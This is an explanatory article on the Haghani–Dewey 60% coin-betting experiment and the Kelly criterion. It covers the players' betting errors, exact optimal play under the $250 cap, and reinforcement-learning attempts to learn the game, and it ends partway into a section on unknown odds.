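# The Haghani–Dewey biased coin experiment and Kelly betting in practice

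## What was the coin game, and what does the Kelly criterion advise?

The Haghani–Dewey biased coin experiment studied how people size their bets when the odds favour them. Victor Haghani, a former partner in the failed hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management and founder of the investment firm Elm Partners, ran it with Richard Dewey, then at the bond manager PIMCO. They gave 61 people, mostly finance students and young professionals, $25 each and let them bet for half an hour on a simulated coin with a 60% chance of heads. The players knew the odds and kept what they won, up to a limit. Most still bet badly, and 28% lost almost all their money.

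The usual benchmark for such a game is the Kelly criterion, a rule for betting the fraction of the bankroll (the money a player has in the game at a given moment) that makes it grow fastest in the long run. John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, introduced the rule in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956). He imagined a gambler who gets tips over a communication channel, and showed that at fair odds the gambler's capital can grow no faster than the rate at which the channel transmits information. For the 60% coin, the Kelly bet is 20% of the bankroll.

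### The rules

*Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (Haghani and Dewey, 2016) describes an experiment in which players sat in conference rooms or classrooms in groups of 2 to 15, each with a laptop, and could not talk or look anything up. The written instructions gave the odds in bold as 60% heads and 40% tails. On each flip, a player could bet any amount, from one cent to the whole bankroll, on either side. Bets paid even money, so a $5 bet won or lost $5. Anyone who accepted the $25 starting bankroll had to stay the full thirty minutes, even after going bust.

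The players also knew that there was a maximum payout, but they learned that it was $250 only when they placed a bet that could reach it. Each flip took about four seconds, partly to create suspense and partly to limit the number of bets. At one bet every six seconds, players had time for about 300.

A dollar bet on heads earns 20 cents on average and a dollar bet on tails loses 20 cents, so choosing a side is easy, but deciding how much to bet is hard.

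### Why 20%

Edward Thorp, the mathematician who applied Kelly's rule to blackjack, considers two extreme strategies in *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market* (Thorp, 2006). Staking everything on every flip maximizes the expected bankroll, but the player will almost surely be ruined. The chance of ruin is lowest with the smallest bet allowed, which wins very little. A bet between these extremes looks better, and since every flip offers the same odds, it is plausible to bet the same fraction *f* of the bankroll each time.

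A win then multiplies the bankroll by 1+f and a loss multiplies it by 1−f. After W wins and L losses, in whatever order, the original $25 has become

25 × (1+f)^W × (1−f)^L.

Logarithms turn this product into a sum. Over many flips the share of wins settles near the win probability *p*, here 60%. Dividing the sum by the number of flips therefore leads to the growth rate, the expected change in the logarithm of the bankroll per bet:

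G(f) = p ln(1+f) + (1−p) ln(1−f).

The slope of expected log growth is p/(1+f) − (1−p)/(1−f), which is zero at f = 2p − 1. The slope falls as f rises, so this is the only peak. With p = 0.6, the peak is at f = 0.2.

The first Kelly bet is $5 on heads. A win raises the bankroll to $30 and the next bet to $6, while a loss lowers them to $20 and $4. Because the bets shrink with the bankroll, a Kelly bettor would never run out of money if there were no one-cent minimum.

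The results below compare betting different fractions of the bankroll on each flip, starting with $25 and playing 300 flips with no cap on the payout. The median is the result with 180 heads and 120 tails.

| Fraction bet on heads | Growth rate per flip | Median result | Mean result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.0150 | about $2,280 | about $9,500 |
| 20% | 0.0201 | $10,504 | $3,220,637 |
| 30% | 0.0147 | about $2,090 | about $980 million |
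| 40% | −0.0024 | $12 | about $266 billion |
| 100% | minus infinity | $0 | about $14 trillion trillion |

In the 40% row, the typical result is to lose half the starting bankroll, even though the coin is as favourable as before and the player always bets on the more likely side. Five flips typically give three heads and two tails. Betting 20% each time multiplies the bankroll by 1.2³ × 0.8², or 1.106. Betting 40% multiplies it by 1.4³ × 0.6², or 0.988, so the player loses about 1.2% every five flips despite winning most of them. Recovering from a 40% loss takes a 67% gain, but a win adds only 40%.

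For small bets, the growth rate is close to (2p−1)f − f²/2. The first term is the average profit, which is proportional to the bet, and the second is the growth lost to volatility, which is proportional to the square of the bet. The two cancel at twice the Kelly fraction. For the 60% coin, the exact break-even point is slightly lower, about 38.9%, and betting more than this shrinks the bankroll towards nothing if play goes on long enough. Underbetting does much less harm. Half the Kelly fraction keeps about three quarters of the growth rate, which is one reason many practitioners prefer it.

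### Three million dollars on average, ten thousand in the middle

In the last two columns of the table, the gap between the mean and the median widens quickly as the bet size rises. At 20% the mean is about 300 times the median, and at 40% the mean is far larger still, while the median is below the starting stake.

A 20% bet adds 4% to the expected bankroll on each flip ($1 on the first $25), so the expected bankroll after 300 flips is 25 × 1.04³⁰⁰, or $3,220,637. Only about 4% of games end above that average, because doing so takes at least 195 heads. The average is so high because the winnings in those games are very large. Haghani and Dewey calculate that 210 heads would pay about $2 billion. A player with 180 heads gets $10,504.

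Betting everything on every flip is the extreme case. After ten flips, an all-in player has a 0.6% chance of holding $25,600 and a 99.4% chance of holding nothing. The mean is still $155, about six times the starting stake. After 300 flips, the chance of having any money left is about 3 in 10⁶⁷, but no other strategy has a higher mean, so a player who cared only about expected dollars would have to bet this way. Ben Lynn, in the web essay *The Kelly Criterion*, thinks this has a better claim to be called a paradox than the St Petersburg game, the old puzzle about a lottery with an infinite expected prize, because it needs no infinite payouts.

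The eighteenth-century mathematician Daniel Bernoulli dealt with the St Petersburg lottery by valuing wealth by its logarithm, so that each doubling is worth the same, an approach economists call log utility. A player with log utility and no outside wealth (money not at stake in the game) would choose exactly the Kelly bet. That player would value 300 uncapped flips the same as a sure $10,504, which is also the median result of betting this way.

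### What does Kelly prove?

Haghani and Dewey looked through finance syllabi at five leading American business schools and found no mention of Kelly. They wondered whether to blame Paul Samuelson, a Nobel laureate economist at MIT who argued against the criterion for decades. The dispute determines in what sense a player who bets something other than 20% is making a mistake.

In a passage that Lynn quotes, Kelly wrote that the choice of the logarithm had "nothing to do with the value function" a gambler attaches to money. Logarithms add up over repeated bets, so the law of large numbers applies to them. It follows, according to Thorp, that with probability one a Kelly bettor's bankroll eventually becomes an arbitrarily large multiple of the bankroll of anyone using an essentially different strategy. The expected time to reach a distant goal is also, in the limit, the shortest possible.

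A Kelly bettor can take a long time to pull ahead. Thorp calculates that after 10,000 flips of a 51% coin, the Kelly bettor is on average only half a standard deviation ahead of someone who bets half as much. The lead grows faster with the 60% coin, where someone who bets 20% of their money on each flip finishes ahead of someone who bets 10% on the same flips about four times in five after 300 flips.

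Samuelson's *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (2011), a reprint of a 1979 note, grants that the log maximizer will, "with odds that go to one as N soars, beat me". His objection is that being probably ahead is not everyone's goal. It goes back to his earlier paper, *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), which argues that a person living at bare subsistence could sensibly refuse a long run of favourable bets even if the chance of a terrible loss were less than one in a million.

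Samuelson later made the point with three imaginary investors in letters to William Ziemba, a finance professor at the University of British Columbia who defended Kelly betting. Tom values wealth by its square root, Dick by its logarithm, and Harriet, the most cautious, by minus one divided by wealth. With the 60% coin, Tom would bet 38.5% of his bankroll on each flip, Dick 20% and Harriet 10.1%, however many flips there were.

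If Dick persuades Harriet to bet the Kelly fraction of 20%, a win divides her "one over wealth" by 1.2 and a loss divides it by 0.8. On average, it is multiplied by 0.6/1.2 + 0.4/0.8, which is exactly 1, so she gains nothing by her own measure. To her, 300 flips of a very favourable coin are then worth only the $25 she started with. At her own 10.1%, they are worth about $526. She knows that Dick will probably finish richer, but she minds bad runs more than he does, however long the game.

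Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, concedes nearly all of this, including that Kelly betting maximizes expected utility only for log utility and that no number of bets guarantees a good result. Ziemba supplies evidence from a simulation of 700 successive bets, each returning an average of $1.14 per dollar staked. In 1,000 runs of full Kelly betting from a starting wealth of 1,000, the median final wealth was 17,269, and 166 runs ended with more than a hundred times the starting sum. But 130 runs ended with no gain, and the worst ended with 18.

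Ziemba defends the rule as useful to people who make many bets and care about growth. He takes the clearest statement of the disagreement from Harry Markowitz, the founder of portfolio theory. If a player's utility depends on final wealth, and the utility function stays the same as the game gets longer, Kelly betting does not approach the best strategy unless that function is logarithmic. If utility depends instead on the growth rate achieved, Kelly is the best strategy in the limit, and no theorem can establish which of the two a player should care about.

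So Samuelson was right about the principle, and a player who bets 10% of the bankroll on this coin may just be careful. But Thorp's results show that someone who always bets more than 20% gets wilder swings and slower growth than someone who bets 20%, which only a taste for long shots can justify. Tom, who has that taste, has a median result of about $34 after 300 flips.

### Why Kelly is only a heuristic in this game

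Haghani and Dewey call the Kelly criterion a "useful heuristic" but do not claim that its 20% bet was the best in their experiment. They give reasons to bet less and reasons to bet more. Most people tolerate less risk than log utility implies, which favors smaller bets. On the other hand, the players had other money besides the $25. Someone with log utility and $10,000 of total wealth would want to bet $2,000 on the coin, far more than the whole bankroll, and so should bet more of the $25 than Kelly suggests.

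The $250 cap changes the advice more, because Kelly betting is designed for unlimited growth and winnings above the cap are worthless. A player with $240 who follows the rule bets $48, but a win can add only $10 to the payout. That bet loses $13.20 on average, even though the coin still favours the player. A $10 bet would be enough to reach the cap.

The fixed number of flips also affects how much to bet. At the Kelly growth rate, going from $25 to $250 takes about 114 flips; with bets of 10% of the balance, it takes about 153. Both are well under 300, so the faster growth adds little, and smaller bets lose less money in a bad run. Near the end of the half hour, a larger bet can be better. With one flip left and $25 in hand, betting everything has an expected payout of $30, compared with $26 for the Kelly bet.

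Haghani and Dewey suggest starting with bets of 10% or 15% of the bankroll, then cutting the fraction further as the bankroll nears the cap, by an amount that depends on the time remaining. They describe this strategy as simple but not strictly optimal. The best bet depends on the bankroll and the number of flips left, and finding it exactly requires working backwards from the last flip.

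## How did the 61 players bet, and which of their bets were mistakes?

The 49 men and 12 women who played seemed well prepared. They included economics and finance students and 14 analysts and associates from two leading asset managers. A proctor explained the rules, and the players answered questions about their background before the game and about their experience afterwards. Everyone had to stay for the full half hour, so nobody could leave early by betting recklessly.

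Haghani and Dewey counted players who finished with at least $200 as having reached the cap, and those who finished with less than $2 as having gone bust.

| Final bankroll | Players | Share | Average payout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $200 or more | 13 | 21% | about $250 |
| $2 to $200 | 31 | 51% | $75 |
| Less than $2 | 17 | 28% | about $0 |
| Everyone | 61 | 100% | $91 |

A third of the players finished with less than their starting $25. Of these, 17 went bust, so only about three had a smaller loss. Bad luck does not explain the results, because 59.6% of the 7,253 flips came up heads, close to the expected 60%.

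In Haghani and Dewey's simulation, players who bet a constant 10%, 15% or 20% of their bankroll on heads reached the cap about 95% of the time, for an average payout just under $240. Even constant bets of 5% or 40% reached it about 70% of the time, more than three times as often as the real players. But the simulation allowed 300 flips, while the real players averaged about 119. Some stopped early because they had gone bust or reached the cap, but slow play probably accounts for part of the gap.

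### Fifteen percent on average

The average bet was 15% of the bankroll, within the range that Haghani and Dewey recommend. But most players reached that average by betting too little on some flips and too much on others, which is much worse than betting 15% every time. A player who bets 5% on seven flips out of nine and half the bankroll on the other two also averages 15%. Steady 15% bets on heads have a growth rate of 0.0188 per flip, while this player's growth rate is slightly below zero.

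Eighteen players bet everything on a single flip. An all-in bet has a 40% chance of ending the game if it is on heads and a 60% chance if it is on tails, which some of them chose. If all 18 had gone all in once, on heads, about seven would have gone bust. Haghani and Dewey do not report how many of the 17 busts happened this way. They also do not report how much money the all-in players had left at the time, which matters because staking a last dollar costs much less than staking $25.

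Quite a few players thought it best to raise their bets after losing, as in the martingale, a gambling system of doubling the bet after each loss. Others made small bets of a constant size, apparently to avoid ruin and finish ahead, but 300 bets of $1 on heads add only about $60 on average. The players' betting did not improve as the game went on.

Haghani and Dewey explain the mistakes mainly by the fact that nobody had taught the players how to size a bet. Only five of the 61 had heard of the Kelly criterion, and in interviews after the game, players found betting a constant share of the bankroll surprisingly unintuitive. Knowing about it did not seem to help two of the five. One barely doubled the starting stake, and the other only broke even after about 100 flips.

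A later experiment, reported in *Edge & Endowment Insensitivity in Bet Sizing* (Atanasov, Dana and colleagues, 2019), tested how people bet when they are told the Kelly bet. Players bet on a coin whose chance of heads varied and was shown on the screen. One group of 109 also saw a tip giving the Kelly bet in cents, while another group of 103 did not. On a measure of how strongly bets responded to the odds, where 1 means as strongly as Kelly advises, the group without tips scored 0.24 and the group with tips scored 0.68. In both groups, players also bet a smaller share of their bankroll when they had more money. Ignorance of the formula therefore seems to be a large part of the problem, but many people do not follow the advice even when they see it.

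People may size bets poorly even if they have the right attitude to risk. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (2021) reports an experiment in which people's risk preferences came close to log utility when gains and losses multiplied their wealth. The paper also notes that nobody had yet shown whether people can find the Kelly strategy by intuition.

### Betting on tails

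Forty-one players (67%) bet on tails at least once, 29 of them more than five times, and 13 on more than a quarter of their flips. Betting on tails that often can cancel the coin's advantage. Someone who bets 20% of the bankroll every time but picks tails on a quarter of the flips wins only 55% of the bets and has a growth rate of about zero.

Bets on tails are the clearest mistakes in the experiment. A player with $25 who bets $5 will end up with either $30 or $20 whichever side they pick, but the chance of getting $30 is 60% with heads and only 40% with tails. Anyone who prefers more money and believes the odds should choose heads, regardless of their attitude to risk, their outside wealth or the cap. Economists say that the heads bet first-order stochastically dominates the tails bet. Agranov, Healy and Nielsen use this kind of choice to study why people randomize.

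Curiosity could excuse a few tails bets, especially small ones, since a one-cent bet on tails loses only a fifth of a cent on average. Haghani and Dewey do not report how large the tails bets were, but they doubt that curiosity explains more than one or two per player.

Some players may also have doubted the stated odds. Of those who answered a question about this after the game, 75% said they believed the coin had a 60% bias towards heads. Even if all 61 had answered, that would leave only about 15 doubters, far fewer than the 29 people who bet on tails more than five times. And the 13 most frequent tails bettors were more likely to choose tails right after a string of heads, which should have made a doubter more confident that the coin favoured heads.

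That timing fits the gambler's fallacy, the belief that tails is "due" after a run of heads. Haghani and Dewey also mention the hot hand fallacy, the belief that a streak will continue, but this would have led players to bet on heads after such a run. They also name the illusion of control, anchoring and sunk-cost bias, though the experiment did not test for any of these separately.

Another possible explanation is probability matching, the habit of guessing each outcome about as often as it occurs. With the 60% coin, someone doing this would bet on tails 40% of the time and win only 52% of bets. Lo, Marlowe and Zhang (2021), in *To maximize or randomize?*, had 82 volunteers guess 200 times which of two film stars' pictures would appear next, when one of them appeared 70% of the time. Always guessing the more common picture earned the most on average, but many volunteers mixed their guesses.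 Those who had taken classes in probability and statistics mixed them more, perhaps because they were trying to beat the game. If the same is true of the coin game, the players' training may have done little to stop them from betting on tails. But Lo and colleagues' volunteers had to work out the odds as they played, while Haghani and Dewey's players were told them in writing.

### Can it be rational to bet everything on heads?

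A large bet on heads is harder to call a mistake, because the right size depends on the player's goals, outside wealth and guess about the cap. Viswanathan (2016) argues in *Generalizing the Kelly Strategy*, a reply to Haghani and Dewey, that even an all-in bet can be rational for someone with money outside the game.

With one flip left, a player with log utility should bet 20% of total wealth, which is the bankroll *g* plus the outside wealth *w*. As a fraction of the bankroll, this is

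(2p − 1)(1 + w/g).

A player with $25 in the game and $100 outside it has $125 in total, and 20% of that is $25, the whole bankroll. Most of the players presumably had more than $100 outside the game, so with log utility they would have bet the whole bankroll on the last flip.

In a longer game, going bust also means losing the chance to bet on the remaining flips. To find the best strategy, Viswanathan uses the fact that bets pay even money, so the bankroll before a flip is always halfway between the two amounts it can become. Choosing a strategy is therefore the same as choosing a final bankroll for every possible sequence of heads and tails, as long as the simple average of these bankrolls equals the starting stake. For a sequence that occurs with probability *q*, the best final bankroll is

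max(0, q/ν − w),

where ν is a constant that makes the average come out right. Each sequence with many heads is more probable than each sequence with few, so the player ends up with money after many heads and with nothing otherwise.

In Viswanathan's example, a player whose outside wealth is 1,000 times the stake plays a game of 25 flips with no cap. The best first bet is about 66% of the stake, or about $16.50 for someone with $25 in the game and $25,000 outside it. This is more than three times the Kelly bet.

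By the formula, a player who bets this way needs at least 20 heads in the 25 flips to avoid going bust, and the chance of getting them is about 3%. Exactly 20 heads wins about $7,500, and 25 heads wins about $222,000. Risking $25 for prizes like these makes sense for someone with $25,000, but Haghani and Dewey's game capped winnings at $250.

Because of the cap, there is little reason to bet everything early. For someone with $25,000, a gain of up to $250 is so small that maximizing log utility leads to nearly the same bets as maximizing the expected payout. An all-in bet on the first flip has a 40% chance of ending the game, so even if every player who won it went on to reach the cap, the average payout would be only $150, compared with nearly $240 from steady bets over 300 flips. *The Kelly Coin-Flipping Game*, an essay on Gwern Branwen's website, calculates that a player who wants the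 highest expected payout should bet all $25 only when there are three or fewer flips left. With 25 flips left, the best bet is about $9, and with 100 left it is about $4.

The players did not know that the cap was $250, but guessing a moderately higher one would not have justified going all in early. Haghani and Dewey thought players could reasonably assume a cap of no more than $1,000. With that cap, going all in on the first flip would pay at most $600 on average, while steady Kelly betting would reach $1,000 in more than 80% of 300-flip games. Going all in early would make sense only for a player who expected a much higher cap, had time for only a few flips, or strongly preferred long shots.

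### Doubling after a loss

Viswanathan also proves that if a risk-averse player bets optimally, the final bankroll depends only on how many heads come up, not on the order of the flips. The players who doubled up after losses were using a martingale, which violates this condition. Someone who starts with a $1 bet on heads and doubles it after a loss breaks even if the first two flips are heads then tails, but is $1 ahead if they are tails then heads.

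These two sequences are equally likely, so a risk-averse player would rather be 50 cents ahead after both. The player can do this by betting $1.25 first, then 75 cents after a win or $1.75 after a loss. Two heads still win $2 and two tails still lose $3, as with the martingale. So the martingale adds risk without raising the average profit, although the better plan also bets more after a loss than after a win.

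A $25 bankroll is also too small for much doubling. Four losses in a row, of $1, $2, $4 and $8, leave the player with $10, too little for the next bet of $16.

### A small study with no comparison group

Haghani and Dewey did not measure the players' attitudes to risk, so it is hard to judge those who bet small amounts. They may have been very cautious, or they may have wanted to win more and not known how. The erratic bettors are easier to criticize, because someone with a stable attitude to risk would not bet very different shares of the same bankroll from one flip to the next, except near the cap or the end of the game.

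The experiment also had no comparison group in which people played after a lesson on bet sizing, with the cap announced in advance, or with their own money. It therefore shows that these players bet badly, but not how much of this was due to poor training, the hidden cap or the free stake. With only 61 players, the observed 28% is consistent with anything from about 18% to 40% of similar people going bust.

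Each person played only one session. After discussing Kelly betting with the players, Haghani and Dewey felt that the players would do better if they played again, but did not test this. No direct replication of the experiment seems to have appeared. The closest later study, by Atanasov and colleagues, used different odds and much smaller stakes.

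## What is the best possible play, and can a learning program find it?

The best play depends on the goal. The calculations below are for a player who wants the highest expected payout, knows about the $250 cap from the start and gets exactly 300 flips. The real players knew neither the cap nor the number of flips. Maximizing the expected payout suits anyone for whom $250 is a small sum.

With these assumptions, dynamic programming solves the game exactly by working backwards from the last decision.

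### Working backwards from the last flip

The value function V(w, b) is the expected final payout under best play when the player has a bankroll of *w* and *b* flips left. With no flips left, the player keeps the bankroll, so V(w, 0) = w. Before that, the player chooses a bet *x* on heads, anywhere from zero to *w*. Winning raises the bankroll to *u* = w + x, or to $250 if that is less, and losing lowers it to *d* = w − x. The best bet is the one that gives the highest value:

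V(w, b) = max over x of [0.6 × V(u, b − 1) + 0.4 × V(d, b − 1)].

With one flip left, a player with $25 should bet it all, for an expected payout of $30. A player with $200 should bet only $50, because a larger bet risks more money without raising the payout above $250. A computer can calculate the best bet and expected payout for every bankroll with one flip left, then use those payouts to find the best bets with two flips left, then three, and so on up to 300.

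The experiment allowed bets in whole cents, which gives 25,001 possible bankrolls. Finding the best play over 300 flips requires comparing about 47 billion bets. A player who bets optimally ends with $246.61 on average. *The Kelly Coin-Flipping Game* and an independent solution in the Michael James on Money blog post *Investing Lessons from Gambling on Coin Flips* (2016) both give this figure. Allowing fractions of a cent raises the average by only three hundredths of a cent. Optimal betting reaches $250 in 98.64% of games.

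Gwern Branwen's first program, written in the statistical language R, took about 16 hours to reach 150 flips, even with coarser bets. A Haskell program solved the full game in about an hour. A contributor called FeepingCreature then cut this to about eight seconds on a 2016 laptop, with a C program that kept only two lists of values in memory at a time and split the work among eight threads. Caio Oliveira's *KC exact solution* (2017), a C++ program, also gave $246.606, in 21 seconds.

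### A budget for lucky sequences

Arthur Breitman, another contributor to Branwen's essay, found a formula that gives the value without any search if bets can be fractions of a cent. It is easiest to see why the formula works from Viswanathan's budget rule, under which the player can choose any non-negative final bankrolls whose simple average over all sequences equals the stake.

The player can therefore treat the game as dividing a budget among the 2^b possible sequences of *b* flips. A $25 stake provides $25 per sequence, or 25 × 2^b dollars in total. A dollar of payout costs the same on every sequence, but with this coin, a sequence with one more head is 1.5 times as likely. The best plan is to put $250, the most the cap allows, on each of the sequences with the most heads, then move to sequences with fewer heads until the budget runs out.

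With four flips, there are 16 sequences and a budget of $400. Four heads in a row has a probability of 0.1296, and putting $250 on it leaves $150 for the four sequences with three heads. Each of these has a probability of 0.0864, so the expected payout is

0.1296 × 250 + 0.0864 × 150 = $45.36,

which is also what the backward calculation gives.

The player can divide the $150 among the three-head sequences in any way without changing the expected payout, but the division determines the first bet. The first bet is $6.25 if all the money goes on the sequence that starts with tails and $25 if it all goes on sequences that start with heads. Every first bet between these amounts is equally good. The Kelly bet of $5 is slightly too small, and lowers the expected payout to $44.93 even if the player makes the best bets afterwards.

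For any number of flips, let *k* be the number of heads at which the budget runs out, and let *N* be the number of sequences with more than *k* heads. Then

V(25, b) = 250 × P(more than k heads) + (25 × 2^b − 250N) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(b−k).

Breitman arranged the formula differently, but it gives the same values.

In the 300-flip game, the stake is a tenth of the $250 cap, so the player can arrange to finish with $250 on a tenth of all possible sequences of flips. Sequences with at least 162 heads make up 9.2% of the total, and the remaining money goes to sequences with 161 heads. The player therefore reaches the cap if about 54% or more of the flips are heads. This would happen one time in ten with a fair coin, but it almost always happens with the 60% coin, which lands heads 180 times on average.

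This also explains why the best bets do not depend on the win probability, a surprising result that Michael James on Money reports. As long as heads is more likely than tails, sequences with more heads are more probable, so the player should buy them in the same order. The expected payout falls to $168.56 with a 55% coin and is almost exactly $250 with a 70% coin. Unlike the best bets, the Kelly bet would change, rising from 10% of the bankroll to 40%.

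With 300 flips left, first bets from $1.99 to $3.16 are all equally good. The Kelly bet of $5 is too large here, but a player who makes it once and then plays perfectly ends up with only about three cents less, on average, than one who plays perfectly from the start.

### How much does Kelly betting give up?

Someone who bets 20% of the bankroll every time loses more. Branwen simulated 5,000 games of this strategy for nearly every number of flips up to 300, stopping each game if the player reached the cap. The table compares some of the results with the exact values for best play.

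| Flips | Best play | Betting 20% each time | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $30.00 | $26.00 | $4 |
| 4 | $45.36 | $29.30 | $16 |
| 23 | $93.85 | $58.70 | $35 |
| 50 | $139.36 | $110.10 | $29 |
| 119 | $205.29 | $185.00 | $20 |
| 300 | $246.61 | $236.20 | $10 |

The difference is largest at 23 flips, where Branwen's simulations of both strategies put it at about $36. In 23 flips, betting 20% of the bankroll each time rarely gets a player near the cap, and a higher expected payout requires much bigger risks. The best play wins about $250 in roughly three games out of eight and nothing in almost all the others. Many people would give up that much expected payout to avoid such a high risk of winning nothing, and so would someone with log utility and no outside wealth.

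With 300 flips, the two goals conflict much less, because best play rarely ends in ruin. Branwen's summary puts the gain from exact play at $6.60, measured against Haghani and Dewey's estimate of just under $240 for steady bets of 10% to 20%. Compared with the simulated 20% bettor, the gain is about $10. Branwen also simulated other constant fractions, and about 12% did best, although 5,000 games per fraction may be too few to distinguish 12% from nearby fractions.

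### A fairer standard for the players

The real players' average payout of $91 is 37% of the $246.61 that best play is worth over 300 flips. But they averaged only about 119 flips each. Best play over 119 flips is worth $205.29, and $91 is 44% of that.

Even this lower standard has problems, because the number of flips depended partly on how the players bet. If we count only the flips they made, a player who lost everything in the first minute isn't penalized for missing the rest of the game. But the 300-flip standard counts taking ten seconds over a bet as a mistake.

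Best play for 119 flips ends with nothing in about 18% of games, which also makes the players' bust rate of 28% look less extreme. A player who expected a short game and wanted the highest average payout would have accepted a substantial risk of ruin. Michael James on Money argues that, because of the cap, it is misguided to criticize players just for departing from Kelly. This is a good defence of some unusual bet sizes, but it doesn't justify betting on tails.

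### What if the player does not know the odds?

Branwen and a contributor known as nshepperd also solved a version in which the player does not know the win probability and has to estimate it during the game. The player starts with a range of beliefs about the coin and updates them after each flip using Bayes' rule. The order of past flips does not affect these beliefs, so the program only needs to track the number of heads, the bankroll and the flips left.

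In the main calculation, the player starts with the beliefs of someone who had no idea about the coin and then saw seven heads and three tails. This player expects to win $207.24, but wins $245.68 on average with the actual 60% coin. A player who knows the odds and also bets in whole dollars wins $246.21 on average, so not knowing the odds costs only 53 cents. Branwen's figure of about $1 is higher because it compares the uninformed player's whole-dollar bets with an informed player's bets in cents.

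Branwen's explanation is that good players bet small amounts early on anyway, which gives them time to learn about the coin. The budget rule suggests a stronger reason, which is that the best bets are the same for every win probability above 50%. A player who was sure that heads was favoured would therefore lose nothing by not knowing the exact probability. The simulated player started with an 11% belief that tails was more likely, so an early run of tails could make it bet too little.

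### Learning by trial and error

All of these solutions use the rules of the game. A reinforcement learning program instead plays many times and adjusts its choices according to a numerical reward. Branwen tried this in about 2017 with two methods from a software library, and the first attempts went badly.

One method was the deep Q-network, or DQN, which DeepMind had developed to play Atari games. It uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action on a fixed list. An Atari controller has only a few buttons, but betting in cents gave the program 25,000 actions, with no built-in information that a bet of $5.00 was much like a bet of $5.01. Most of these bets were also larger than the bankroll, and the game treated them as all-in. After hours of training, the program still went bust every time.

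The timing of the reward made this worse. The program received its payout only at the end of the game, so it had to survive 300 flips before it could learn from a success. A program that bets at random almost never survives that long, and DQN never received a reward.

Deep deterministic policy gradient, or DDPG, suits this game better because one network chooses the size of the bet directly, while another estimates how good that bet is. But the first network's outputs soon drifted to very large positive or negative numbers, which the game turned into bets of everything or nothing. Branwen fixed this by limiting the output to between 0 and 1 and multiplying it by $250. Multiplying it by the current bankroll would have been better, because the network would not have had to learn to lower its output after every loss to keep betting the same fraction.

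Another problem was discounting, which makes later rewards count for less. The usual setting multiplies a reward by 0.99 for each step of delay. After 300 flips, a reward keeps only 5% of its value, so the final payout hardly matters when the program chooses its first bet. Branwen recommended either a factor of 0.999, which keeps 74%, or no discounting.

With constrained bets and adjusted settings, DDPG earned about 0.8 dollars per flip, compared with 0.82 for the best possible play. Over 300 flips, that is about $240 compared with $246.61. The program had clearly learned to play well, but 0.8 is too rounded to show whether it beat simple 20% betting.

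Branwen also tried a harder game that hid the win probability, the cap and the number of flips and changed them every game. Nobody knows the best possible score for this version. DDPG's first attempts earned about 0.7 per flip, or roughly $210. The exact strategy for the original game averaged only $140.64, because it stopped at $250 even when the cap was higher and often went bust when the coin was unfavourable. A third learning method, the cross-entropy method, never did better than about $120.

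The summary at the top of Branwen's essay is more negative than these results. It calls DDPG's performance with default settings unacceptable and suggests it may need better tuning. Branwen planned 120 training runs of about eight hours each to find better settings for the harder game, but the essay gives no results from them.

A neural network can represent a good solution. When Branwen trained a small one directly on exact values, its typical error was less than $4, and a random forest, which averages many decision trees, was off by about $1. The difficulty was finding good bets when rewards were rare.

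### Later attempts with other games

Nobody seems to have published a later attempt to train a program on Haghani and Dewey's capped game, but researchers have tried similar games. In *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023) used a fair coin and no cap. Heads adds 50% to the amount bet and tails takes away 40%, so the Kelly bet is 25% of the bankroll. They trained a program with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning method. The reward after each flip was the money the program had just won or lost.

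Even with frequent rewards, the program's median final bankroll was 0.00025 in 100 test games of 1,000 flips, each starting with 100. Baumann and colleagues then trained the program again, rewarding it with the change in the logarithm of its bankroll. The median rose to 5,645, still far below the best possible median of about 50,000, which comes from betting exactly 25% of the bankroll each time.

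The first program may not have failed at its own task, which was to get the highest average. It averaged about 48,000 over a million test games, compared with 15,883 for the second program over 100 games. A few enormous wins made up for ruin in most of the other games. The cap in Haghani and Dewey's game rules out such wins, so a program that maximizes the expected payout over 300 flips would also reach $250 almost every time.

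In the tutorial *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026) use the same PPO result to argue that expected reward is the wrong goal when a single long run matters. They review three ways to change what the program learns. Their argument is reasonable for an uncapped game, but it is about which goal to choose, not whether PPO can pursue it.

*Learning to Bet for Horizon-Aware Anytime-Valid Testing* (2026) offers a closer parallel to the cap and the time limit. It studies statistical tests in which a bettor wagers against a hypothesis and rejects it if the bankroll reaches a target before a deadline. The paper uses DQN to choose among only three bets: half the estimated Kelly bet, the full Kelly bet or the largest bet allowed. This avoids the 25,000 separate actions that Branwen's DQN couldn't handle. The network also receives the time remaining and the distance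 to the target, and the program adjusts any bet outside the permitted range.

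## How does Kelly betting fare when the odds are unknown?

Haghani and Dewey told their players the win probability, but traders and sports bettors have to estimate it. An error in the estimate leads to an error in the size of the Kelly bet. At even money, each percentage point added to the estimated win probability adds two percentage points of the bankroll to the bet. A Kelly bettor who thinks the 60% coin is a 70% coin will bet 40% of the bankroll on each flip, and at that size the bankroll tends to shrink.

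A bettor who can repeat the same bet hundreds of times can learn the odds from the results. In Branwen's version of the coin game with an unknown win probability, a good player made only 53 cents less on average than if they had known it. Learning the odds is harder in markets and football matches, because every bet has its own odds and happens only once.

### Why many bettors use half Kelly

Many practitioners protect themselves with fractional Kelly, which means betting a fixed share, often half, of the Kelly bet. When bets are small, betting *c* times the Kelly fraction yields about c(2 − c) times the maximum growth rate. On the 60% coin, half Kelly therefore yields about three quarters of the maximum growth rate, and double Kelly yields none.

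Doubling a bet is thus much worse than halving it, but equal errors in the win probability reduce growth by about the same amount. A player who thinks the 60% coin is a 50% coin does not bet and has a growth rate of zero, barely better than the −0.0024 of someone who thinks it is a 70% coin. But the overconfident player also endures much larger swings, and overestimates are more likely to lead to bets. Someone who picks the most favourable-looking of many possible bets will tend to pick those whose chances they have overestimated.

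Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *KellyBench*, a test of AI models on football betting, give a formula for the cost of a wrong estimate. For a full Kelly bettor facing odds with no bookmaker's margin,

growth rate = D(truth, odds) − D(truth, estimate).

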